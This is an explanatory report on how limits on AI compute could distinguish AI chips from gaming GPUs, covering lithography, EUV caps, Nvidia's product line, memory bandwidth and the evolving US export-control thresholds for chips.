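# Gaming GPUs, consumer AI chips and the line that AI-specific compute limits must draw

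## Why a limit on AI chips needs a definition of an AI chip

The term "AI chip" usually means a processor that does neural network arithmetic fast enough to train the networks or run them for many users. The United States has restricted exports of such chips since October 2022, and several research groups have proposed international limits on making them. Each of these limits has to specify which chips it covers. This is hard because the factories that make AI accelerators also make processors for phones, laptops and gaming PCs, often with the same machines, and a good gaming card runs many AI models well.

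### What a GPU computes

A graphics processing unit (GPU) began as a helper chip for drawing images. Games build a scene out of many small triangles. When the player turns, the GPU recomputes the position of every corner by multiplying a list of four numbers by a four-by-four table of numbers, called a matrix. This takes sixteen multiplications and some additions. Because each corner can be computed independently, a GPU has thousands of simple arithmetic units that work in parallel, while a PC's central processor (CPU) has a handful of more capable cores.

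Neural networks, the technology behind current chatbots and image generators, use the same operation on a larger scale. Each layer takes a list of inputs x and computes its outputs y by the rule y_i = Σ_j W_ij · x_j, where the W are weights, the values the network has learned. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, and each weight requires one multiplication and one addition for each fragment of text. Here too, the outputs do not depend on one another, so a GPU can divide the work among its arithmetic units.

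*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) traces the start of the deep learning era, around 2010 to 2012, to the first use of GPUs for training. The image-recognition network that made the method famous in 2012 was trained on two GeForce GTX 580s, cards that Nvidia sold to gamers. Since 2018, Nvidia's GeForce RTX cards have also included circuits that multiply small matrices directly, which games use to sharpen low-resolution frames with a neural network. Fast AI arithmetic is therefore useful even in a card meant only for games.

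That arithmetic is used for both training and inference. Training sets the network's weights by repeatedly running examples from an enormous body of text or images through it, measuring the error and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce it. Inference is the use of the finished network, for instance to predict the next word of an answer. One training run takes far more computing than one answer, but popular services give a great many answers, and Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that most AI computing already went to inference.

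The difference matters for any limit because training a large model and running one need different hardware. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange corrections to the weights, so they need fast links. Chips that serve text can work with much slower ones. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose a safeguard based on this difference. A group of 128 chips with fast links among themselves and a very slow link to the outside could still answer users' questions, but could not efficiently join a larger training run. Similarly, a gaming card without fast links can be poor for training the largest models but good for running smaller ones.

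### Wafers, dies and EUV scanners

Chipmakers work on wafers, discs of silicon usually 300 millimeters across. They print circuits onto the wafer layer by layer and then cut it into rectangles called dies. A die becomes a usable chip once the maker has packaged and connected it. Before any losses to defects, one wafer has room for about 90 dies of 609 square millimeters (the size of a top gaming GPU of 2022) or more than 600 phone processors of 100 square millimeters.

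A process node's name, such as "5 nanometer", refers to a generation of manufacturing technology and no longer matches any measurement on the chip. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, has a "5nm" process whose finest metal lines repeat every 28 nanometers, according to the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis argues that a ban on lithography equipment should be based on that distance, called the minimum metal pitch.

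Lithography is the printing step. A scanner projects a pattern from a master plate, the mask, onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. How fine a pattern it can print follows from the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k1 · λ / NA

The smallest feature a scanner can print in a single exposure is CD = k1 × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how much light the optics collect, and k1 is a factor for the rest of the process that cannot fall below 0.25. The older deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion scanners use 193-nanometer light with an NA of 1.35, so their limit is about 36 nanometers. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5-nanometer light, and the standard model has an NA of 0.33, so its limit is about 10 nanometers. Lines that repeat every 28 nanometers are roughly 14 nanometers wide, so a single EUV exposure can print them but a single DUV exposure cannot.

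The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of EUV scanners. A scanner has more than 100,000 parts and ships in 40 freight containers, according to *The Chip-Making Machine at the Center of Chinese Dual-Use Concerns*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). China has a prototype EUV scanner, which the think tank CNAS (2025) called "headline-grabbing", while noting that lithography tools take years to become commercially viable.

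Many products depend on EUV lithography machines. In *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, VerWey dates the first commercial electronics made with EUV to 2019 and says that the most advanced AI chips, smartphones, autonomous driving systems and high-performance computers now contain EUV-made parts. Current laptop processors and Nvidia's gaming cards from the RTX 40 series of 2022 onward do too. The large memory makers also use EUV to print a few layers of their newest products.

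Manufacturers can also make capable chips without EUV, using several DUV steps to build up a fine pattern in place of one EUV exposure, though this takes longer and costs more. SemiAnalysis notes that TSMC and China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, both reached the 7-nanometer generation without EUV. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) describes how SMIC and its main customer, Huawei, are now repurposing older DUV immersion tools, though Huawei's output remains a fraction of what the US-led industry makes. A limit on EUV scanners would still allow chipmakers to use this method.

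### How export controls sort chips

Export controls are the only limits on AI chips that governments have so far applied at scale, and they depend on classification. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which assign controlled goods an Export Control Classification Number. The number for advanced AI chips is 3A090, in which the 3 stands for electronics and the A for hardware. Whether a seller needs a license depends on this number, the destination, the buyer and the use. A license exception lets a seller ship without a license under stated conditions. *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a table by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, lists only three exceptions for the semiconductor items newly controlled in the first round of rules. These are RPL, GOV and TSU, which cover such cases as repair parts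 and government use. A later exception, NAC, allows some chips above a threshold to be exported after the seller notifies the government.

The text of export control entry 3A090 has changed repeatedly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) brought advanced computing chips under control as an interim final rule, so BIS asked for comments after issuing it. A year later, in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS replaced the first paragraph of 3A090 and its four sub-paragraphs with two simpler ones. BIS amended the entry again in January 2025 and corrected it four weeks later in its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

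Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think the 2023 version of the definition mostly worked. After the rewrite, buyers who had been getting around the rule legally turned to smuggling, which suggests that the definition now covered the chips they wanted. This evidence is indirect but reasonable for high-end chips, and weaker for gaming hardware, which the rules were largely meant to spare. Sastry and colleagues describe the aim as controlling data-center computing without needlessly harming uses such as gaming, and warn that consumer chips are becoming powerful enough to serve the purposes the controls were meant to block.

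### What an EUV cap would be

An EUV cap is a proposed limit on the number or use of EUV scanners, meant to restrict how many leading-edge chips the world can make. No country has enacted one. The closest published plans come from researchers who want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists restricted access to EUV machines among the possible tools and sketches a worldwide moratorium on new AI computing hardware.

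Monitoring chip production is attractive because there are few places to watch. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, counts one maker of EUV machines, three makers of the fast stacked memory that AI accelerators use, and one company, TSMC, that fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors could make random visits to check that chipmaking equipment is still in the factory and on the production line where it was registered. Such checks look far easier than searching for millions of graphics cards.

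Governments already control where EUV scanners go, which is different from a cap. US and allied rules keep the machines out of China, but Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* reports that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML that Washington believes one may have arrived there anyway. The same article describes the MATCH Act, a bill before Congress that would forbid selling advanced machines to Chinese chipmakers or servicing them. In a Dutch proposal that goes further, Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten want ASML to sell its most advanced scanners only to organizations that respect the rule of law and develop AI safely and under democratic control. Van Gerven (2026), in *You can’t address AI’s risks by banning ASML’s exports*, shares their worry about AI but holds that only international agreements can put meaningful guardrails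 on it.

All of these measures restrict who can buy scanners. An approved buyer may own as many as ASML can deliver and print whatever it likes with them. A cap would limit the total, including for approved buyers. The Netherlands could perhaps limit the supply of new machines on its own, but limiting the use of installed machines would need the consent of the places that host them, including Taiwan, South Korea and the United States.

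The larger difference in deciding which chips count is timing. The rule behind 3A090 applies to a finished product, so an official or a seller can look up the chip's speed, measure the die, check the memory, read the advertising and ask where the box is going. A cap applies to the scanner before any product exists, and regardless of destination, so a phone for the home market uses up the same scarce scanner time as a server for export. A tight cap without an exemption would squeeze phones, laptops and game consoles along with AI accelerators, but an exemption requires somebody to decide what a wafer will become before it has been made into chips.

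### One die, three products

Nvidia's AD102 shows how awkward it can be to decide which chips count as AI chips. TSMC makes this large GPU die on a 5-nanometer-generation EUV process. Nvidia sells it as the GeForce RTX 4090 for gaming PCs, as the RTX 6000 Ada for professional workstations, and as the L40 and L40S for servers. These products differ in memory, cooling, software and price, but they all use the same die design.

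An inspector beside the lithography scanner could identify the AD102 from its mask, but not which card each die would go into. Chipmakers test each die after the wafer is finished, switch off faulty blocks, and assign it to a product according to what still works and what customers are buying. If gaming cards were exempt and server cards were not, Nvidia could print AD102 wafers under the exemption and decide afterwards which dies to put in server cards.

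The most advanced AI chips outperform gaming GPUs at AI work by much less than they outperform consumer CPUs. Aarne and Petrie wrote in 2025 that Nvidia's best gaming cards were "not dramatically less powerful" for AI than its best data-center GPUs. Advocates of strict limits tend to see less of a problem here. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an advocacy page from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, holds that tracking the most advanced AI chips would have few side effects because they are so specialized. It says a $30,000 Nvidia H100 is typically tens to thousands of times better at AI work than a standard computer, but that comparison is with consumer CPUs.

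In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a draft treaty that defines AI chips as circuits designed primarily for AI computations, but adds that the term may include hardware designed for something else that can be repurposed. In their notes, they say that current AI chips are easy to distinguish from, for example, smartphone chips by their large fast memory and matrix-multiplication blocks, but concede that no clear line separates AI chips from others. Both remarks can be true if chips at the extremes are easy to classify and those in the middle, such as the AD102, are not. For computers already in use, they avoid the problem by adding up the capacity of a whole cluster, whatever chips are in it. This method can't be used at the scanner, because there is no cluster yet to measure.

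An exemption for gaming cards, phones and laptops depends on three questions. First, can any test (raw speed, speed for a given area of silicon, memory bandwidth, intended use) separate AI chips from the rest, and can anyone apply it early enough in manufacturing to be useful for a cap? Second, if the tests wrongly exempt some capable chips, how much AI work could a determined buyer do with them? Third, would the cap still be effective enough to be worth having with the exemption in place?

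## How gaming cards differ from data-center AI chips

In 2022, Nvidia announced its best gaming card, the RTX 4090, and its best data-center chip, the H100. TSMC makes both on the same process, but the H100 is far better at AI work. Part of its advantage is built into the silicon and cannot be changed once the wafer is finished. The rest comes from the parts Nvidia mounts around the die, settings in the finished chip, and the terms of a software license. Manufacturers and workshops could easily get around a legal test based only on the cooler or the memory chips.

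### Six products from four chip designs

The table compares two gaming cards, a server card, a workstation card, the H100 and Rubin, the top data-center GPU that Nvidia sells in 2026. The gaming card figures come from Nvidia's architecture paper for the RTX 50 series, and the RTX Pro 6000 figures come from its matching paper on professional cards. The H100 figures come from Nvidia's product page and from Nvidia (2022), a technical introduction to the chip. The Rubin figures come from Nvidia's page on its newest server racks. The L40S figures come from *NVIDIA L40S*, a product page by PNY, which sells Nvidia's professional cards.

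| Product | Die | Die area (mm²) | Process | Memory | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 16-bit speed (TFLOPS) | Fastest link (GB/s) | Launch price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | AD102 † | 608.5 | TSMC 4N | 24 GB GDDR6X | 1,008 | 165 | PCIe 4: 64 | $1,599 |
| L40S (server) | AD102 † | 608.5 | TSMC 4N | 48 GB GDDR6 | 864 | 366 | PCIe 4: 64 | – |
| RTX 5090 (gaming) | GB202 ‡ | 750 | TSMC 4N | 32 GB GDDR7 | 1,792 | 210 | PCIe 5: 128 | $1,999 |
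| RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell (workstation) | GB202 ‡ | 750 | TSMC 4N | 96 GB GDDR7 | 1,792 | 504 | PCIe 5: 128 | – |
| H100 SXM (data center) | GH100 | 814 | TSMC 4N | 80 GB HBM3 | 3,350 | 990 | NVLink: 900 | – |
| Rubin (data center) | Two dies | Up to 858 each | TSMC 3 nm | 288 GB HBM4 | 19,200 | 4,000 | NVLink: 3,000 | – |

Daggers mark products that share a die. TFLOPS are trillions of arithmetic operations per second, here on 16-bit numbers, long the usual format for training. Nvidia often advertises twice these speeds by assuming that half of the weights are zero and the chip can skip those multiplications. The table's figures exclude this doubling. PCIe is the standard slot that connects expansion cards to a computer. NVLink is Nvidia's own direct connection between GPUs.

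Rubin has two dies because a lithography scanner can expose only about 858 square millimeters at a time. When Nvidia presented the design, Wccftech (2025) described both dies as being as large as that limit allows. The 3-nanometer process is the least certain entry because its source is a cloud company's blog post, Thunder Compute's *Nvidia Rubin Architecture* (2026).

Nvidia gave launch prices for its gaming cards, including $1,999 for the RTX 5090 (The FPS Review, *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs*). It sells its other products mostly through server makers and resellers, whose prices vary. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives a price of $30,000 for an H100, about 19 times the launch price of an RTX 4090. At those prices, the H100 costs about $30 per TFLOPS and the RTX 4090 about $10, or about $5 in a faster, less exact 16-bit mode. This agrees with the estimate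 in *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that high-end consumer GPUs deliver three to six times more theoretical performance per dollar.

The manufacturing process does not help distinguish gaming cards from data-center chips. Five of the six products use the same TSMC process, and only Rubin, the newest, uses a more advanced one. The name of a chip generation can also mislead. Nvidia uses "Blackwell" both for the gaming die GB202 and for a data-center GPU that, according to Nvidia, joins two dies of the maximum size. HWCooling's *Blackwell* notes that the data-center version uses 4NP, a tuned variant of the 4N process used for the gaming cards. Under an EUV cap, an inspector who knew only the process could tell very little about whether a wafer was meant for AI.

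### What the silicon fixes

The RTX 4090 has 512 tensor cores, the blocks that multiply small matrices, and the H100 has 528. Each H100 tensor core does far more work per clock cycle, so the H100 is six times as fast as the RTX 4090 on 16-bit numbers, or three times as fast when the RTX 4090 uses a less exact mode. Nvidia made room for these more powerful cores by leaving out most of the graphics hardware. According to Nvidia, only two of the H100's 66 processing clusters can run graphics programs. In the RTX 4090, part of the chip is taken up by 128 ray-tracing cores, which compute how light bounces around a game scene and do little for a neural network.

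No one can turn ray-tracing cores into tensor cores, so this difference is permanent, but it is a difference of degree. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which doesn't use the tensor cores, the RTX 4090 is faster than the H100, at 83 TFLOPS against 67. The RTX Pro 6000, which uses a gaming die, reaches half the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic. A speed threshold could separate any two of these products, but there is no wide gap between their speeds where it would obviously belong.

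Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, separates the products more cleanly. It depends on the number of data wires, w, and the speed of each wire in gigabits per second, r:

B = w × r / 8

The RTX 4090 has 384 memory wires that each run at 21 gigabits per second, which gives 1,008 gigabytes per second after dividing by eight to convert bits to bytes. The H100's wires run at only about a quarter of that speed, but it has 5,120 of them, about 13 times as many.

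A gaming card uses GDDR memory, in chips that sit on the circuit board around the GPU. Data-center GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the GPU in the same package, on a base with wiring fine enough to fit many more connections. Nvidia built GDDR controllers into the AD102 and GB202 dies, so a workshop cannot fit them with HBM. This may be the hardest difference to undo.

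Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a language model answers. To produce each token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, the chip has to read every weight in a standard model. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. An RTX 4090 can read that about 63 times a second and an H100 about 209 times, so those are their maximum speeds in tokens per second for a single user. Serving many users at once raises the total, because one read of the weights can produce a token for each of them.

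The gap in memory bandwidth has grown since 2022. The H100 had 3.3 times the bandwidth of the RTX 4090, and Rubin has almost 11 times that of the RTX 5090, which is still Nvidia's best gaming card in the table. IAPS also found that data-center GPUs were improving faster than consumer ones, and that GPU makers benefit from maintaining this difference because it leads companies to buy the more expensive data-center products. But it cautioned that the trend could reverse, especially if consumer cards became the only way for GPU makers to sell into China's AI market.

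The other large hardware difference is in the links between chips. The RTX 3090, a high-end gaming card from the generation before the RTX 4090, had an NVLink connector. Nvidia dropped it from the 4090, and Nvidia's specifications for that card list only a PCIe Gen 4 connection. PCIe Gen 4 carries 64 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, compared with 900 for the H100's NVLink.

The L40S, the server version of the same die, also lacks NVLink. Source Code's reseller listing *NVIDIA L40S ADA GPU Computing Accelerator* gives it as "Not supported". Since even business customers cannot buy an AD102 with NVLink, its absence looks like a property of the die rather than a feature Nvidia switched off for gamers. The RTX Pro 6000 also has only PCIe.

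A test based on fast links would therefore be hard to cheat, but it would miss some chips that Nvidia sells for AI. One is the L40, an earlier server card with the AD102 die, which Nvidia marketed as an ideal platform for training on a single GPU.

### Memory capacity and cooling

Memory capacity is an unreliable way to identify an AI chip because it is easy to change while keeping the same die. The L40S has twice the memory of the RTX 4090, which uses the same die. The RTX Pro 6000 also shares a die with the RTX 5090 and has three times the memory, with identical bandwidth. The memory chips are separate from the die, and Nvidia chooses their capacity and whether to mount them on one or both sides of the circuit board. Workshops in China have learned to increase a card's memory after it is sold.

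The H100 data-center chip has less memory than the RTX Pro 6000 workstation card, so a limit on memory capacity alone would catch the workstation card first. If the limit applied to cards as sold, it would also miss any gaming card that had memory added later.

The cooler and the shape of the card are even easier to change. An RTX 4090 draws 450 watts and has a bulky cooler with its own fans, which suits a PC case with space around the card. Servers pack cards side by side and use the server's fans to push air through the whole row. The L40S suits this layout because it is two slots wide, has a 350-watt limit and has no fans (Nvidia, 2024). The H100 in the table is a module that draws up to 700 watts and plugs into a special server board, though Nvidia also sells an H100 as an ordinary two-slot card.

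A card's power use is partly adjustable. Nvidia sells the RTX Pro 6000 in a 600-watt version and a 300-watt version called Max-Q, which has the same die and number of cores but runs at a lower clock speed. The Max-Q reaches 439 TFLOPS on 16-bit numbers, compared with 504 for the 600-watt version, so halving the power reduces speed by only 13 percent. An operator who wants to fit many gaming cards in a small space can similarly give up some speed to reduce power, and can replace the coolers. IAPS lists form factor among the practical problems of using consumer GPUs for large AI jobs, but judges these problems manageable with substantial engineering effort.

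### A 70-billion-parameter model on each card

The differences combine when a model is too large for one card. A model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training, and capable models that anyone can download often have 70 billion of them. The memory they need, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight.

At 16 bits each, 70 billion parameters take 140 gigabytes. Operators can round the parameters to fewer bits, a step called quantization. The model then takes 70 gigabytes at 8 bits and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. However, 4 bits allow only 16 possible values, which can make the answers worse. The next table gives the smallest number of cards that can hold the parameters.

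| Product | Memory per card | 16 bits (140 GB) | 8 bits (70 GB) | 4 bits (35 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| L40S | 48 GB | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| H100 SXM | 80 GB | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell | 96 GB | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Rubin | 288 GB | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These are minimums, because a model also needs memory for the conversation. For every token it has read or written, it stores intermediate results for reuse in what is called the KV cache. Meta's Llama models with 70 billion parameters store 2,048 numbers per token in each of 80 layers, or about 0.33 megabytes per token at 16 bits. A conversation of 8,000 tokens adds about 2.6 gigabytes, and one of 128,000 tokens adds about 42. Three RTX 4090s that hold the 8-bit model have only 2 gigabytes left, enough for about 6,000 tokens in total, so a service with many users would need a fourth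 card.

The cheapest option is two RTX 4090s, which together cost about $3,200 at launch and can hold the 4-bit model with 13 gigabytes of memory to spare.

One way to divide a model among several cards is by layers, with the first part of the network on one card and the next part on another. The cards then exchange very little data. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each card passes 8,192 numbers per token to the next, or 16 kilobytes, which PCIe Gen 4 can carry in about half a millionth of a second. But the cards work one after another, so for a single user, six RTX 4090s running the 16-bit model generate about seven tokens per second, no faster than one RTX 4090 would if it had enough memory.

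The other way is to split every layer, so that all the cards work on each token at once. This is faster for each user, but the cards must combine their partial results twice in every layer, or 160 times in an 80-layer model. For a 2,000-token prompt, each card's partial results at each exchange are 2,000 × 8,192 numbers of 2 bytes, or about 33 megabytes. With the usual method for adding up results across six cards, each card sends about 55 megabytes per exchange and 8.7 gigabytes over all 160.

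PCIe Gen 4 carries 32 gigabytes per second in each direction, so the exchanges take about 0.27 seconds. Processing the prompt takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter per token, or 280 trillion operations in all. Six RTX 4090s together reach about 990 TFLOPS, so they finish this arithmetic in about 0.28 seconds. The cards spend about as long waiting for data as computing.

Two H100s would need about 0.14 seconds for the arithmetic and about 0.01 seconds for the exchanges over NVLink. Both times assume peak rates that real systems don't reach, but the comparison explains why six RTX 4090s are a poor substitute for one H100 even though together they match its arithmetic speed. Tom's Hardware's *Exploring the RTX Pro 6000D, Nvidia's China-only GPU* reports that Nvidia's documentation advises operators to split layers only among GPUs connected by NVLink. Nvidia also sells a pair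 of H100 cards with an NVLink bridge and 188 gigabytes of memory for language models of up to 70 billion parameters.

The penalty is smaller when the model then writes its answer one token at a time, because each exchange is only a few kilobytes. It is larger in training, because the cards must also exchange corrections to the weights.

### Limits that Nvidia adds by choice

The RTX 5090 and RTX Pro 6000 have the same die, but the workstation card is 2.4 times as fast on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia switches on more cores in the workstation card, 24,064 instead of 21,760, and runs them at a slightly higher clock speed, 2,617 megahertz instead of 2,407. Together these should make it 1.2 times as fast:

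209.5 × (24,064 / 21,760) × (2,617 / 2,407) ≈ 252 TFLOPS

Nvidia lists 503.8, exactly twice that. The same calculation for the RTX 4090 and its workstation counterpart, the RTX 6000 Ada, gives the same factor of two.

The factor comes from a limit on one type of calculation. When a chip multiplies matrices of 16-bit numbers, it adds thousands of products into a running total. A 32-bit total keeps rounding errors from building up, and the 16-bit column in the first table assumes a total of that size. The GeForce cards do the calculation with a 32-bit total at half the rate of the workstation cards. If the total has only 16 bits, the RTX 5090 reaches 419 TFLOPS, the rate expected from its cores and clock speed.

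Nvidia has applied the same limit to a server card. The L40 and the later L40S both use the AD102 die with 18,176 active cores, and their 32-bit speeds are within about one percent of each other. But Nvidia lists the L40 at 181 TFLOPS on 16-bit numbers and the L40S at 366. The die can run at the full rate, so the L40's lower rate must come from how Nvidia sets up the finished chip. IAPS likewise says that Nvidia has artificially limited the AI performance of some consumer GPUs.

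Nvidia could remove this limit in its next gaming card without changing the die. Outsiders would find it much harder to remove, but they got around a similar limit that Nvidia added to its gaming cards in 2021 to slow cryptocurrency mining.

Nvidia has also restricted its gaming cards by contract. A GeForce card needs Nvidia's driver, the software that lets a computer use it. Around the start of 2018, Nvidia changed the driver license to prohibit use in data centers, except for blockchain processing, the work behind cryptocurrencies. TweakTown's *NVIDIA blocks use of GeForce cards in datacenters* predicted that the change would push data centers toward Nvidia's much more expensive professional lines.

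Under the older version of Nvidia's driver license, the software "is not licensed for datacenter deployment", except for blockchain uses, and the license does not cover the sale of the hardware. The version dated February 25, 2025 (Nvidia, 2025) keeps the ban but drops the exception. The same clause appears in Nvidia's *Terms and Conditions* on its documentation site.

The license clause is a weak barrier to AI work. Neither full license defines a data center, so it is unclear whether a room with 50 gaming PCs counts. A user who breaks the terms loses the license and has to stop using the software and destroy all copies, but it is up to Nvidia to find out and act. The 2025 license lets the driver collect configuration data when a user installs it on Windows, but AI servers mostly run Linux. Governments cannot enforce the clause. It probably matters most to large Western cloud companies, which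 Nvidia could sue and which depend on it for chips.

The warranty is a similar barrier. IAPS lists limited access to support and warranty among the drawbacks of consumer GPUs in data centers, and it recommends that GPU makers void the warranty on cards they suspect of being used there in countries of concern. But losing support and warranty mostly raises costs. If a consumer card costs less than a tenth as much as a data-center GPU, as IAPS estimates, a buyer can afford many spares. Buyers of smuggled or rebuilt cards probably don't expect Nvidia to honor a warranty anyway.

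The clearest deliberate separation is in the versions that Nvidia makes for China, where US export thresholds limit how fast a card may be. The RTX 4090 D, launched only in China in December 2023, uses an AD102 die with 14,592 active cores instead of the RTX 4090's 16,384, a cut of 11 percent. Memory size and bandwidth stayed the same. Nvidia did something similar with the next generation. TweakTown's *Check out these beautiful die shots of NVIDIA's new Blackwell GB202 GPU* reported that Tony Yu, an ASUS executive in China, took apart an RTX 5090 D and found the GB202 die.

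Nvidia made the RTX Pro 6000D, a version of its workstation card, for Chinese companies that wanted to run AI models. Nvidia published no formal specifications, but Tom's Hardware, citing several sources, put its bandwidth at about 1,398 gigabytes per second, 22 percent below the normal card and just under the export limit of 1.4 terabytes per second. It sold for about $7,000. Smuggled RTX 5090s cost as little as half that and by some measures ran the same models faster. Buyers showed little interest in the 6000D, but this may have had more to do with policy than with the card, since China had told its largest technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips at about the same time.

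## Performance, density and memory thresholds in US export rules

Nvidia cut down the RTX 4090 D and the RTX Pro 6000D to fit under limits that BIS has set since October 2022. In four years BIS has measured chips in five ways: link speed, arithmetic speed, arithmetic speed per square millimeter of silicon, memory bandwidth and, at the factory, transistor count. It added several of these measures after chipmakers found a legal way to sell powerful chips under the earlier ones.

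### Speed and links: October 2022

The first version of entry 3A090 covered only chips that met two conditions. A chip's connections to other chips, excluding memory, had to carry at least 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. Its arithmetic speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800.

The link condition fits the purpose BIS gave in the Federal Register, which was to keep China from using supercomputers and AI for nuclear weapons design, military decision-making and mass surveillance. Work on that scale needs thousands of chips connected by fast links. BIS reviewed most applications to ship covered chips to China under a presumption of denial. It put less powerful chips in a separate class, 3A991.p, which needs a license only for a few destinations such as Iran and North Korea.

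Nvidia put the RTX 4090 on sale five days after BIS released the rule. The card does 330 trillion 16-bit operations per second in its fastest mode. Multiplying 330 by 16 gives about 5,280, which met the rule's speed condition. But the card's PCIe link reaches only about a tenth of the rule's bandwidth limit, so the rule did not cover it. The RTX 4090 was the best gaming card available, and the rule excluded it through these technical limits without mentioning gaming.

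Chipmakers could also get around the 2022 rule with a simple redesign. Nvidia's A100, its best data-center GPU of 2020, scored 4,992 on the rule's measure of speed and had NVLink connections of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks Nvidia was selling China the A800, an A100 with 400-gigabyte links. The rule covered chips that "are programmable to have" the higher rate, and Nvidia said nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit. It later made the H800 by cutting the H100's links from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. Both chips kept their full speed on 16-bit numbers.

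Slower links made training large models harder, but there is good evidence that limiting them to the H800's speed did not prevent it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, and wrote its software to keep traffic between the chips low.

### Total processing performance: October 2023

BIS dropped the link condition a year later. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, described the new package in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) as a way of closing loopholes. In the new rule, BIS (2023) responded to 43 public comments on the first version. One commenter thought only a small group of specialists could fully understand that version. BIS disagreed but rewrote the entry to simplify the calculation.

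The new measure of speed is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. The formula has a 2 because datasheets usually count the multiplication and the addition to the running total separately. For most chips, TPP is therefore the advertised speed times the number of bits in each number. The threshold of 4,800 corresponds to 300 TFLOPS on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

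Several details of the definition affect a chip's total processing performance (TPP). The bit length is that of the largest input, not the running total. If a chip has several modes, the one with the highest TPP counts. Speeds that assume the chip can skip zeros do not count, so Nvidia's advertised 1,979 TFLOPS for the H100 counts as 990. The calculation adds together the TPP of all the processing units on a chip and uses the highest speed that the manufacturer claims in its brochures or annual reports.

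For the RTX 4090, this means using the faster 16-bit mode, at 330.3 TFLOPS:

TPP = 330.3 × 16 ≈ 5,285

The 8-bit mode gives the same answer, because the card does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. At 5,285, the RTX 4090 is 10 percent over the 4,800 threshold. The link condition no longer excluded it, so it became a controlled chip, though BIS made gaming cards above 4,800 eligible for License Exception NAC.

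The RTX 4090 D runs at the same advertised clock speed with 14,592 cores instead of 16,384, so its TPP falls in proportion:

5,285 × 14,592 / 16,384 ≈ 4,707

This is 2 percent under the line, so Nvidia gave up about as little speed as it could. A clock speed 2 percent higher would have put the card over the line, and makers of gaming cards routinely sell versions with clock speeds raised by more than that.

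### Performance density

Designers could get around a speed limit on each chip by splitting a large chip into smaller ones. If the H100, which has a TPP of 15,832, were split into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 threshold. A buyer could put four of them in a server to get the same arithmetic speed. The links between them would be slower than the wiring inside one chip, but buyers of the A800 and H800 had already accepted slower links.

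BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the die area in square millimeters. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and a die area of 814 square millimeters, so its density is 19.4. Each of the four smaller chips would also have a density of 19.4, because it would have a quarter of the TPP and a quarter of the area.

The 2023 entry uses speed and density to define two classes of chips. BIS intended to deny most applications to send 3A090.a chips to China, and made the less powerful 3A090.b chips eligible for the NAC license exception.

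| Class | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The performance density threshold of 5.92 is about the density of a very large chip, one with a die of 811 square millimeters and a TPP of 4,800. A chip can approach a TPP of 4,800 while staying below that density only if its die is nearly as large as a lithography scanner can expose at once, and even then it falls under 3A090.b.

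Only the first row applies to a chip not designed or marketed for data centers. The next table shows how much this distinction matters, with speeds given for the mode that has the highest TPP.

| Product | Sold for | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 5,285 | 608.5 | 8.7 |
| RTX 4090 D | Gaming, China | 4,707 | 608.5 | 7.7 |
| RTX 5080 | Gaming | 3,602 | 378 | 9.5 |
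| RTX 5090 | Gaming | 6,704 | 750 | 8.9 |
| L20 | Servers, China | 1,912 | 608.5 | 3.1 |
| H20 | Data centers, China | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 |
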